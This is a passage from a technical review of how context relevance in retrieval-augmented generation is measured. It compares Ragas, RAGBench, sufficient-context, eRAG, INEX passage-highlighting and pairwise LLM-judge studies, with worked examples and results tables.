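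The "Insufficient Information" reply also makes the ratio unstable. If the resident had also asked about parking, a context containing only the closing time would score 1.00 if the judge failed to detect that the parking information was missing, and 0 if it did detect this.

### RAGBench: the share of relevant sentences

Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, kept the idea of a share but added measures of what the answering model does with the context. Their dataset has about 100,000 examples from twelve sources, including medical abstracts, legal contracts, financial reports and a car manual. The definitions, counted in sentences, are:

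relevance = relevant sentences / all sentences in the context

utilization = sentences used for the answer / all sentences in the context

completeness = sentences both relevant and used / relevant sentences

If a context of ten sentences has four relevant ones, and the answer draws on three of those and one irrelevant sentence, then relevance and utilization are both 0.40 and completeness is 0.75. Faithfulness is scored yes or no, and an answer passes only if the context supports all of it.

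GPT-4 made the labels from the question, the answer and the numbered sentences of the context, listing which sentences were relevant and which were used in the answer. Under its prompt, it had to list every useful sentence as relevant but omit any whose removal "would not impact someone's ability to answer the question". By that rule, the leaflet has no relevant sentences, because nobody can answer the question from it. The rule fails when two sentences each contain the answer, because either could be removed without harm and so, taken literally, neither is relevant.

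Friel and colleagues checked the labels using questions about a Jeep manual. GPT-4 agreed with people on the relevance of single sentences 78% of the time, compared with 94% on utilization and 95% on faithfulness. The relevance and utilization figures come from only 40 examples, which the researchers labelled themselves.

The faithfulness figure excludes some answers. Annotators had marked each sentence of an answer as supported by the manual, in conflict with it, or neither. Friel and colleagues dropped every answer with a "neither" sentence, which raised agreement on whole answers from 76% to 93%. They explain that many of these sentences were harmless filler, or remarks that the manual didn't cover something. But an invented claim that the manual doesn't address would also be "neither", so dropping these answers probably removed some of the hardest cases.

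They then compared four cheaper judges with GPT-4's labels. For relevance they report the root mean square error, a typical distance between the judge's share and GPT-4's. For faithfulness they report the AUC for spotting unfaithful answers. These are averages over the twelve sources:

| Judge | Error on relevance (0 is perfect) | AUC on faithfulness (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with the labelling prompt | 0.19 | 0.56 |
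| Ragas | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| TruLens | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa, trained on RAGBench | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The table doesn't show which quality is harder to judge, because its two columns can't be compared. It does show that the prompted judges were barely better than chance at finding unfaithful answers, far below the 0.95 on WikiEval. An error of about 0.20 on relevance isn't impressive either. If the true shares varied as much as the Ragas scores in the telecom study, which had a standard deviation of 0.20, always guessing the average would do equally well.

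The definition probably explains most of TruLens's error. If TruLens rates how relevant a text is, rather than the share of its sentences needed to answer the question, it could reasonably give the council notices 0.8. The RAGBench share is 0.10, so that score would count as an error of 0.70 even though the judge had interpreted the text correctly.

Training DeBERTa on GPT-4's labels made it much better at judging faithfulness but hardly any better at judging relevance. The relevance labels may have been too noisy to learn from. GPT-4 is prompted to ignore the answer when it marks relevant sentences, so the same search results should get the same relevance score whichever model writes the answer. But in a trial with 100 questions, the average relevance for one search setting varied between 0.62 and 0.66, so the labels for single questions must have varied more.

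That trial also showed a drawback of measuring context by its share of relevant text. When a keyword search returned four passages instead of two, average relevance dropped from 0.64 to 0.46, even though the longer context presumably included the same two passages and so could answer at least as many questions.

A yes-or-no judgement of relevance avoids this problem. Friel and colleagues had GPT-4 label the ARES mock systems, then ranked the systems by each measure. When they counted a context as relevant if it had any relevant sentence, Kendall's tau averaged 0.97 over four datasets. When they used the share of relevant text, it averaged 0.86, which they attribute to differences in context length. The test favours the yes-or-no measure because the mock systems' true scores are also based on counting each passage as either right or wrong. Still, GPT-4 ranked the systems better on yes-or-no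 relevance than on faithfulness, where tau averaged 0.88.

### Sufficient context: can the question be answered?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that "relevant" can mean anything from containing the answer to being on the same topic, so they ask whether the context is sufficient instead. They define context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context.

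Only the existence of an answer matters, so the judge doesn't need a reference answer. The answer needn't be true, so the council's page is sufficient for the question about Saturdays even if it is out of date. "Plausible" means the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

Joren and colleagues also settle some borderline cases:

- The reader may combine facts but may not supply missing links. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about where Bob was born.
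- If the question is ambiguous, the context must clear up the ambiguity and answer the question. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context about two Mias is sufficient if it tells them apart and gives a sport for each.
- If the context is ambiguous, it must contain enough to decide between the answers. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle the country, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

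They tested judges on 115 human-labelled pairs of questions and contexts, and deliberately made the pairs hard. Many of the insufficient contexts mention the person or thing in the question, as the library leaflet does. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 93% of the pairs with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. Checking whether the known correct answer appears in the context gave the right label for 81%.

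The published figures imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient. With the worked example, Gemini correctly labelled 58 of those and 49 of the 53 insufficient ones, which gives a kappa of 0.86. That is much higher than GPT-4o-mini's 0.59 to 0.72 on the ragR chunks, though the models and texts differ. With 115 pairs, the 95% interval for the accuracy is about 87% to 96%.

The accuracy doesn't carry over to every kind of question. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, used the same rating method with GPT-4o on other datasets. GPT-4o was right on 84% of HotpotQA questions and 88% of a similar Wikipedia set, but on only 59% of questions about Reddit posts and 59% of MuSiQue-Full, where roughly half the questions have no answer in the context. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels in the datasets. For HotpotQA, for instance, the researchers made insufficient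 contexts by removing the passages listed as supporting the answer, but a remaining passage might occasionally contain the answer too.

Jain and Garimella found that judges have most trouble when the reader has to infer the answer. One of their questions is how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the context, the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model called this context sufficient in one run but insufficient in another, where it reasoned that the total might include other income. The dataset's label is "sufficient", but the second verdict seems at least as good, especially under the rule against supplying missing links. Jain and Garimella conclude that sufficiency ranges from strict literal matching to everyday inference, and that the developer has to choose how much inference to allow.

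Their own method asks a model to name what is missing from the context, then asks GPT-4o to check whether it is really missing. This method beat the simple rating on nine of eleven datasets. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 70% against the simple rating's 83% on one and 58% against 78% on the other.

Sufficiency also applies to tasks other than short factual questions. *SkillPager* (2026) retrieves fragments of task instructions, and its judge decides whether they include every step, parameter and constraint that the task requires. The judge agreed with people on 82% of 96 pairs, with a kappa of 0.65. On half of these pairs, the judge's three votes had split two to one. If such splits are rarer in practice, agreement should be closer to the 85% on unanimous pairs. For long reports, where no single sentence is the answer, *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form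 RAG* (2025) breaks the request into sub-questions and measures how many of them the context can answer. Compared with 226 human ratings, the model judge underestimated what the context could answer.

### eRAG: does the answering model succeed?

A context can be sufficient and still not help, because the answering model misses the crucial sentence. It can also help without being sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that strong models gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore drop the separate judge and let the answering model's success decide. Their method, eRAG, has three steps:

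1. Give the answering model the question and one retrieved document, without the others.
2. Compare its answer with the reference answer. The result is the document's score.
3. Repeat this for every retrieved document and combine the scores, for instance by taking their average or the highest one.

In symbols, the score of document d for question q is

G(d) = E(M(q, {d}), y)

where M is the answering model, y is the reference answer and E is the measure of success, such as an exact match.

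Salemi and Zamani then gave the model all 50 retrieved documents at once and tested whether the combined scores predicted the quality of its final answer. The tau here compares questions, not systems. It is high if the questions with better-scoring documents also get better answers. For each source of document labels, these are the results with the best way of combining them, using a keyword search:

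| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Document contains the answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Human labels | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Salemi and Zamani conclude that the best judge of the documents is the model that uses them. The human labels look almost useless in this comparison, but they were very coarse. People marked whole Wikipedia pages as relevant, and the researchers counted every 100-word passage of a marked page as relevant. Most of those passages probably don't contain the answer. Mistral 7B is also a small model, so we can't infer much about current judges from its row.

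eRAG has a built-in advantage as well. Its scores and the final answer come from the same model, and the same reference answer decides whether both are right. If the model knows the answer from its training, every document seems to help and the final answer is right too, which raises the correlation even if the documents are about swimming pools. On FEVER the model only has to classify a claim, so it can often succeed by guessing.

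eRAG also tests documents one at a time, so when an answer needs two documents together, both can score zero. Because eRAG needs reference answers, a team without them can't use it in place of Ragas.

eRAG also changes what agreement with people would mean. A document can be useful to one answering model and useless to another, so annotators who only read the text can't know the right label. The answering model in these experiments was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters. A modern model would find the answer in many documents that T5-small couldn't use.

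### Opposite verdicts on the same contexts

These are the verdicts on the council notices and the library leaflet, with each context treated as a single document for eRAG:

| Definition | Council notices | Library leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas ratio or RAGBench share, counting only sentences needed for the answer | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ragas ratio or RAGBench share, counting every sentence on the subject | 0.10 | 1.00 |
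| Sufficient context | Yes | No |
| eRAG | 1 if the model finds the answer | 0 unless it guesses right |

A developer who accepts any context with a score of at least 0.5 would reject both contexts under the strict share, accept only the leaflet under the loose share, and accept only the notices under sufficiency. These decisions could differ even if every judge read the texts correctly.

Commercial tools have the same problem. Promptfoo's *Context relevance* score is the share of sentences in the context that the answer strictly requires, so the notices would get 0.10. Splunk's *Context relevance* score measures whether the context as a whole can answer the question, so the notices should score high. Splunk recommends retrieving more chunks when the score is low, whereas a low Promptfoo score often means that the search returned too much. Promptfoo warns that a low score can accompany good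 or bad retrieval, but its sample configuration requires at least 0.3, which would reject the notices.

### What became of the Ragas ratio

Es and colleagues have since dropped the ratio from their software. An older page of the documentation, Ragas' *Context Relevancy*, still explains it with a question about the capital of France. The high-relevancy example has two sentences, one of which names Paris. The low-relevancy example adds two more about wine, caves and palaces. If only the sentence that names Paris counts as relevant, the scores are 0.50 and 0.25, although both contexts answer the question equally well.

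Es and colleagues removed this score in version 0.1.11, according to their release notes. Haystack, a widely used toolkit, consequently dropped the score from its Ragas integration on 24 July 2024, according to its *Changelog*. *QuIM-RAG* (2025) still uses the old definition to describe the Ragas score.

The current score combines two ratings of the whole context, each from 0 to 2, where 1 means partially relevant. The software halves the ratings and averages them, so ratings of 1 and 2 give 0.75. Ragas says it made the change deliberately because the new score is cheaper, more reliable and less prone to errors in splitting text into sentences.

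The documentation also describes the aim as unchanged, which is harder to accept. In its example, the question is when and where Albert Einstein was born. One chunk gives the date and another the place, and the context gets full marks because the two together answer the question, which is close to a test of sufficiency. The published scale has no deduction for superfluous text, although penalising such text was the main purpose of the 2023 definition.

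The middle rating is also ambiguous. The council notices could get a 1 because only part of the text is relevant, and the leaflet could get a 1 because it is on the subject but doesn't answer the question. A tie between these two contexts would be of little use to a developer.

Besides context precision and context recall, Ragas now has a score called context utilization, which, despite its name, differs from the RAGBench share. The judge compares each chunk with the system's answer, so no reference answer is needed. However, a chunk that misled the model into a wrong answer would presumably count as useful.

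### How much of the difficulty is the definition?

Unclear definitions probably account for much of the disagreement between methods. The largest failures on context relevance so far are Ragas's 23% accuracy in the ARES tests and TruLens's error of 0.65 on RAGBench. In both cases, the score and the labels seem to have measured different things.

The main objection is that people can agree closely about context once told what to look for. Annotators did so on WikiEval and in the ragR study, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other.

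This objection is right about people, but it is evidence against the judge only if the judge had the same instructions. In the WikiEval experiment, the judge's prompt was looser than the definition. Joren and colleagues gave their judge a careful definition, and its verdicts were close to the human labels. Adding one worked example, which mainly clarifies the definition, raised the number of correct verdicts from 100 to 107 out of 115.

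GPT-4o's 59% on MuSiQue-Full suggests that some of the difficulty remains even with a clear definition. Friel and colleagues offer a good reason, which is that a judge has to work out what the answer should be before it can tell which sentences are relevant, and almost everything a search returns will look related to the question. Finding the sentences an answer used is easier because the judge can compare the answer with the context.

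Their 40 Jeep examples fit this explanation, since GPT-4 matched the same researchers on the same texts for 94% of sentences when judging utilization but only 78% when judging relevance. But the instruction for relevance was also vaguer. Having two people label the sentences independently would help separate the two causes. If they also agreed on only 78% for relevance, the instruction would be the more likely cause, whereas 95% agreement would point to GPT-4.

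## Marking the relevant passages in long Wikipedia articles

Es and colleagues gave no figures for their claim that ChatGPT struggled to select the crucial sentences in long contexts. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, came closest to testing it. They had language models copy out the relevant parts of about 10,300 Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the relevant text. The models found most of the highlighted text but also copied a lot that people had not highlighted.

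### What people highlighted

The articles come from INEX, a series of yearly evaluations for search engines that return parts of documents instead of whole ones. For each query, an assessor highlighted all the relevant text and nothing else in articles that the competing search engines had found. Researchers from the competing groups did this work unpaid, and where possible they assessed queries they had written themselves. Trotman and Jenkinson, in *IR Evaluation Using Multiple Assessors per Topic*, put the average assessment time at nearly seven hours per query in 2006.

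Saha and colleagues used the 2009 and 2010 collections, which have 120 assessed queries and use the same October 2008 copy of Wikipedia. About two thirds of the relevant articles contain a single highlighted passage, and the rest contain several. The relevant articles in the 2009 set range in length from about 200 to 160,000 characters.

Many INEX queries are broad. In one, someone preparing a presentation wants as much information as possible on the Nobel prize. The highlighting can cover most of an article, so this standard is closer to the loose wording of the Ragas prompt than to the strict Ragas definition. In one example from the 2009 labels, it covers 84%. Someone preparing a talk on the Mill Street library could likewise use the whole leaflet, while the resident needs one sentence. The INEX test measures how well a model separates useful text from the rest of a long article, which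 isn't quite the same as finding the one sentence that answers a question.

### Six examples and a measure of overlap

The prompt describes the task and gives six worked examples, each with a query, an explanation of what the searcher wants, an article and the text that a person highlighted in it. The model must then supply the highlighted text for a seventh item. Saha and colleagues tried three sets of examples, with short, long and medium-length articles. They ran all three on the full collections with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

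GPT-4.1-mini mostly did copy and not paraphrase. On the 2009 articles, 89% of its outputs had fewer than 100 characters that didn't come from the article. A program matched each output to the article and compared the result with the human highlighting, character by character:

precision = text selected by both / text selected by the model

recall = text selected by both / text selected by the person

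Suppose a person highlights 200 characters of a page about the library. The model copies 250 characters, 150 of them from the highlighted part. Its precision is 150/250, or 0.60, and its recall is 150/200, or 0.75. A model that copies the whole page always has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the highlighted share of the page. High recall alone therefore doesn't show that a model can pick out the relevant passages.

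### Too much text, not too little

These are the averages over all articles:

| Model | Articles in the examples | 2009: precision | 2009: recall | 2010: precision | 2010: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Short | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| | Long | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| | Medium | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| | Long | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
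| | Medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Recall is higher than precision in every row, so both models tended to copy too much. With the long examples, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases on the 2009 set and 70% on the 2010 set.

How much text GPT-4.1-mini copied depended on the examples in its prompt. When the examples were long articles, it copied more than the person had highlighted in 72% of the 2010 articles. When they were short, it copied less than the person had highlighted in 51% of the 2009 articles. Over-selection therefore seems to depend partly on how much text the model treats as relevant, which the prompt can change. This makes it more plausible that the loose wording of the Ragas prompt contributed to the poor results in 2023.

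GPT-4.1-mini sometimes replied that an article had no relevant information, although people had highlighted something in every one. On the 2009 set, this happened 19 times (0.4%) with the short examples and 340 times (7%) with the medium ones. In a Ragas-style test, using different examples could therefore have changed hundreds of scores to zero.

### Long articles and scattered passages

Precision tended to be lower when only a small part of an article was relevant, particularly in long articles. Saha and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

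Part of the low precision on long articles comes from how little of their text is relevant. Suppose a judge copies 80% of the relevant text in any article and 20% of the irrelevant text. If half of the article is relevant, the judge's precision is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. If a tenth is relevant, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. The judge distinguishes relevant from irrelevant text equally well in both articles, but the second has much more irrelevant text to copy by mistake. Low precision on such articles therefore doesn't prove that long texts confuse the model.

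Both models were also less precise when the relevant text was scattered. On the 2009 set with the long examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision, averaged over queries, was 0.616 on articles with one highlighted passage and 0.495 on articles with several. Llama's was 0.546 and 0.469. A model that copies everything from the first relevant sentence to the last would show this kind of drop, because it would include the irrelevant text in between. But articles with several passages may also be longer or have a smaller share of relevant text, and the comparison doesn't control for either.

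An older test suggests that scattering isn't a problem in itself. In *Needle Threading* (2024), models looked up the values of up to 25 keys in a long list. The number of keys made very little difference to the stronger models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did equally well whether the keys were close together or far apart. But looking up an exact key doesn't require a judgement of relevance, which INEX requires for every paragraph.

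Saha and colleagues also collected the hardest articles, on which neither model had exceeded a precision of 0.2 with any set of examples. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.15 to 0.25 on these, while the other two models had stayed below 0.08. The researchers credit its stronger reasoning, but GPT-4o-mini is older than GPT-4.1-mini and isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. The articles were chosen because the first two models had failed on them, so almost any third model would probably look good by comparison.

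Changing the examples again gave a more useful result. GPT-4o-mini's precision on the hard 2009 articles rose from its previous best of 0.25 to 0.34 with examples in which only a small share of the article was relevant, but fell to 0.16 with examples in which a large share was. The pattern was the same on the 2010 articles.

### Yes or no for the whole article

The models also had to say whether each article was relevant at all, this time without examples. Saha and colleagues added irrelevant articles from a merged ranking of all the search results submitted to INEX. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with 2009 before the slash and 2010 after it:

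| Model | Relevant articles | Irrelevant, ranks 1–100 | Irrelevant, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

Llama accepted far too many irrelevant articles, and the two GPT models rejected too many relevant ones. If relevant articles and top-ranked irrelevant ones were equally common, Llama would be right about 60% of the time on the 2009 set, and GPT-4.1-mini 69% of the time.

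Shared keywords don't explain much of Llama's leniency. On the top-ranked irrelevant articles, its estimated probability of relevance had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with a standard keyword-matching score.

Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini rejected 39% of the relevant 2009 articles when it had to label them but copied too much when it had to mark passages. The definition of relevance may again be responsible. Under the INEX rule, one highlighted sentence makes an article relevant, but a model classifying the whole article could reasonably reject it if nearly all of it is about something else. The council notices, with one useful sentence out of ten, would be relevant under that rule, but a judge might well reject them.

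### What selection errors do to a proportion

The Ragas ratio depends on how much text the judge selects, and not on which text. The amount the model selects is the shared text divided by precision, and the amount the person selects is the shared text divided by recall. Therefore:

measured share = true share × recall / precision

GPT-4.1-mini with the long examples has a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.58. At those values, a true share of 0.20 becomes a measured share of 0.28, compared with 0.23 with the short examples. These figures are illustrations, because average precision and recall don't give the exact average inflation. If precision and recall are both 0.50, the measured share is exactly right, even though half of the selected text is wrong and the judge has missed half of the relevant text.

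As with rankings of systems, an error that affects all contexts equally doesn't change their order. Suppose 20% of one context is relevant, in several scattered passages, and 24% of another is relevant, in one block. If the judge inflates both shares by a factor of 1.4, they become 28% and about 34%, and the second context still scores higher.

Now let recall be 0.80 for both contexts, while precision is 0.495 for the scattered one and 0.616 for the other, the two figures for GPT-4.1-mini. The scores become

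0.20 × 0.80 / 0.495 = 0.32

0.24 × 0.80 / 0.616 = 0.31

The order is now wrong because the judge over-selected by different amounts in the two contexts. If a developer instead accepts every context above a fixed score, inflating all scores by the same amount can do harm, because it lets through contexts that should fail.

Padding a context, as in WikiEval, also lowers precision, but this alone doesn't reverse the order. If 30% of a focused context is relevant, and the judge copies 80% of relevant text and 20% of irrelevant text, it copies 38% of the context. A padded version would score higher only if the judge copied more than 38% of the padding, nearly twice its usual rate for irrelevant text.

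Inconsistent human labels also do little harm to a comparison when they affect everything being compared in the same way. Trotman and Jenkinson used 15 INEX queries for which three to five people had assessed the same articles and disagreed about 221 of 1,471. The researchers made 10,000 artificial sets of labels by picking one person's verdict at random for each article, then used each set to rank 64 sets of search results. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.986 with the ranking based on a single assessor per query, and only sets of results with similar scores changed places. However, the labels were for whole articles, and every search engine was scored against the same labels.

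### One person's highlighting

The main test has only one person's highlighting for each article, so some of the models' errors may be matters of opinion. When two people independently assessed 15 queries at INEX 2006, the text they both highlighted was on average 31% of the text that at least one of them highlighted. The same measure of overlap between GPT-4.1-mini and a person is about 50%, based on the model's average precision and recall. This comparison favours the model, because it only had to mark articles already known to be relevant, while the people also disagreed about which articles were relevant. Still, a precision of 0.60 looks less bad given how much people differ.

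At an INEX workshop in 2006, Trotman, Pharo and Jenkinson had 41 participants reassess the same 15 queries (*Can we at least agree on something?*). People agreed more on which articles were relevant than on which text within them. On one query, four people accepted the same article without agreeing on where the relevant text was. By extrapolation, eight assessors would have no highlighted text in common, and it would take 19 to have no relevant article in common. Trotman and colleagues warn against relying much on extrapolating so far from so few points. Participants were evenly split on whether they preferred passages of a standard size, which alone would produce different boundaries.

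The high human agreement on WikiEval shows that people agree a padded context is worse than the original, but they may still disagree about which sentences are crucial. The Ragas procedure makes the judge pick out the crucial sentences, which is the harder task, in order to decide which context is better.

The INEX study has other limits. Its models were small and not new even in January 2026. Saha and colleagues say they chose them because of the cost of generating so much text. The articles are from 2008, and versions of them were very likely in the models' training data.

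### Evidence selection by newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the INEX test with a leading 2026 model. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) points out that most long-input benchmarks score the final output and reveal little about how the model chose its evidence.

*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) did test that choice. Each of its 823 items pairs a hospital discharge note with a medical condition. The model decides whether the note documents the condition and, if so, lists the sentences that support this. Claude Fable 5 found the largest share of the supporting sentences that medically trained annotators had marked. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best at deciding whether the condition was documented, with an F1 score of 0.62 (F1 combines precision and recall).

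The items are hard because Yang and colleagues chose positive cases that two earlier models had both missed, and because the evidence is often indirect. For example, one note lists three drugs that together suggest kidney failure, but GPT-5 labeled kidney failure as unrelated because the note didn't mention it. When the researchers added statements to the prompt that spelled out what the evidence implied, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The length of the notes doesn't explain the low score, since its correlation with GPT-5's accuracy was 0.02.

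This fits Friel and colleagues' point that a judge has to work out the answer before it can mark the relevant sentences. A stronger model should be better at this, which is probably why Claude Fable 5 leads. But MedicalBench measures only recall for the sentences, so a model that listed the entire note would get full marks. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the best models still select too much.

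*EPPCMinerBen* (2026) measures both precision and recall on messages between patients and their doctors, though with weaker models. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 90% and a precision of 59%, close to the INEX pattern. Adding two examples raised its precision to 74%. The reasoning model QwQ had the opposite problem, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 55%. By the formula above, a true share of 0.20 would be measured as 0.31 with Llama without examples and 0.14 with QwQ. These messages are usually much shorter than encyclopedia articles, so over-selection can also occur in short texts.

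### Does length itself matter?

Fixing the number of sentences a model may select gives the cleanest test of how input length affects this task. In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026), a small model with four billion parameters picked four sentences for each of 300 HotpotQA questions. Quadrupling the inputs from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, lowered the share of supporting sentences found by only four to seven percentage points. The share fell from 0.755 to 0.689 when the added text came from other questions, and from 0.706 to 0.666 when it was further Wikipedia text.

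A long input can also hurt performance after the model has found the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) placed the evidence in one block, with filler between it and the question. Performance fell as the filler grew, even when the model could retrieve the evidence perfectly. *UNREAL* (2026) found that recent open models still did worse as their input grew. Giving a model more selected chunks helped at first, because they included more of the evidence, but eventually the harm from irrelevant chunks outweighed the gain.

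The size of the relevant passage also matters. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding passages of different sizes among roughly 20,000 tokens of related text that didn't contain the answer. Even the shortest passages contained enough information to answer the question. On biomedical questions, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time with the shortest passages and 98% with the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 48% of the time with the shortest and 73% with the longest. Without the surrounding text, both models were right at least 96% of the time.

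Bianchi and colleagues suspect that a longer passage attracts more of the model's attention because it contains more relevant words. They acknowledge that it also makes up a larger share of the input, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, a model most easily misses evidence that is only a sentence long, such as the library's closing time.

### Position in the text

The best-known problem with long inputs in 2023 was that models used information in the middle poorly. GPT-3.5's performance could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant information was there.

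Newer models mostly avoid this position bias in simple cases. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one document containing the answer at five different positions among 20. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy often varied more in other languages, and it varied less when a model reasoned at length before answering. The test was fairly easy, though, because the other 19 documents were random.

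Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. In 18 of them, the version without reasoning cited supporting documents but left out the most relevant one. In another 25, it failed to reconcile contradictory documents. Some failures to select the right evidence therefore seem to come from too little reasoning, and more computation can fix them.

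*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports less reassuring results from placing the task itself, a school maths problem, in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other material. One Qwen model solved 4% of the problems and Kimi K2.5 solved 40%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A judge's prompt can easily avoid this loss of accuracy by putting the question and instructions last.

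Models' weaker performance on the middle of a long text has several possible explanations. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises work that attributes it to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input. Tokens at both ends get a lot of attention whether or not they are relevant, and the first few get some even when they are meaningless.

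Researchers disagree about what causes this. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the architecture, which gives the middle of the input the least influence on the output even before training. It also finds that the dip deepens in the first 100 training steps. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it mainly to what models have to learn. Tasks that require recalling distant information favour the beginning of the input, tasks that depend on recent information favour the end, and training on both weakens performance in the middle. Whichever account is right, the small differences for GPT-5.2 suggest that later training can largely compensate for the effect.

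Position bias probably explains little of the 2023 result. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises research finding that it has only a marginal effect in practical RAG systems, where it affects distracting passages as well as useful ones. Overlooking sentences in a padded context would only lower its score, which should be lower anyway. The clock tower contexts printed in the Ragas paper are also far too short for a model to miss sentences because they are in the middle.

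## Comparing passages in pairs: ties, order effects and inflated relevance

A judge can read two contexts and choose the better one, as the WikiEval annotators did, rather than copy out sentences. ChatGPT's choices were close to chance in 2023, perhaps because the order of the texts affected them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed newer models each pair in both orders, using passages that trained TREC annotators had graded. Reversing the order changed the judge's choice on 30% to 45% of the pairs.

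### Four small models and two orders

The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, open models with three to eight billion parameters. The passages came from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tests of web search. TREC's annotators grade each passage on this scale, and TREC counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it is related to the query but doesn't answer it
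- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other text
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

For each query, Yu and colleagues sorted the passages into best (the highest grade available), acceptable (relevant, but with a lower grade) and unacceptable. They drew up to 20 pairs from each of the three combinations, showed every pair in both orders and made the judge choose one passage each time. The judge counted as right if it chose the better passage twice and wrong if it chose the worse one twice. Contradictory choices counted as a tie.

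These are the results in percent, with 2019 before the slash and 2020 after it. The last column follows from the others:

| Judge | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with half a point per tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 / 54 | 44 / 40 | 6 / 6 | 89 / 90 | 72 / 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 / 60 | 32 / 30 | 10 / 10 | 85 / 85 | 74 / 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 / 61 | 36 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 88 / 88 | 74 / 77 |
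| Qwen 3 8B | 51 / 54 | 45 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 93 / 93 | 73 / 75 |

The paper gives Llama's tie rate for 2020 as 24%, but the three outcomes would then add up to only 94%. The table therefore uses 30%, which brings the total to 100%.

### What a tie is worth

Accuracy is 50% to 61% if ties count as failures and 85% to 93% if one leaves them out. Giving half a point per tie puts Gemma's 2019 result between the two:

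50.35 + 43.72/2 = 72.21

The same verdicts can therefore be reported as an accuracy of 50%, 72% or 89%. A developer who asked once per pair, in a random order, would get 72% on average, because exactly one of the judge's two choices is right when it contradicts itself.

The strict figure of 50% is better than random guessing would achieve. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the better passage in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first passage would never do so. With half a point per tie, both would score 50%.

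The ranking of the judges also depends on how ties are scored. On the 2019 data, Llama ranks first when ties count as failures and last when they are excluded. Qwen tied most often but made the fewest errors on the remaining pairs. When a tie counts as half a success, all four judges score within about two points of each other.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable when they express a clear preference and that their main weakness is failing to detect differences. The 93% probably overstates their reliability a little, because the pairs on which a judge is consistent are probably the easier ones. Nearly a third of the pairs that set a best passage against an unacceptable one also ended in ties, though these should have been easy to judge.

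The paper calls these ties *overrating* because the judge treats a worse passage as equal to a better one. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) also interprets contradictory choices as equal relevance. But a judge may contradict itself because it underrates the better passage or favors passages in a certain position. Scores for single passages are better evidence of overrating.

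### Single passages: too many accepted

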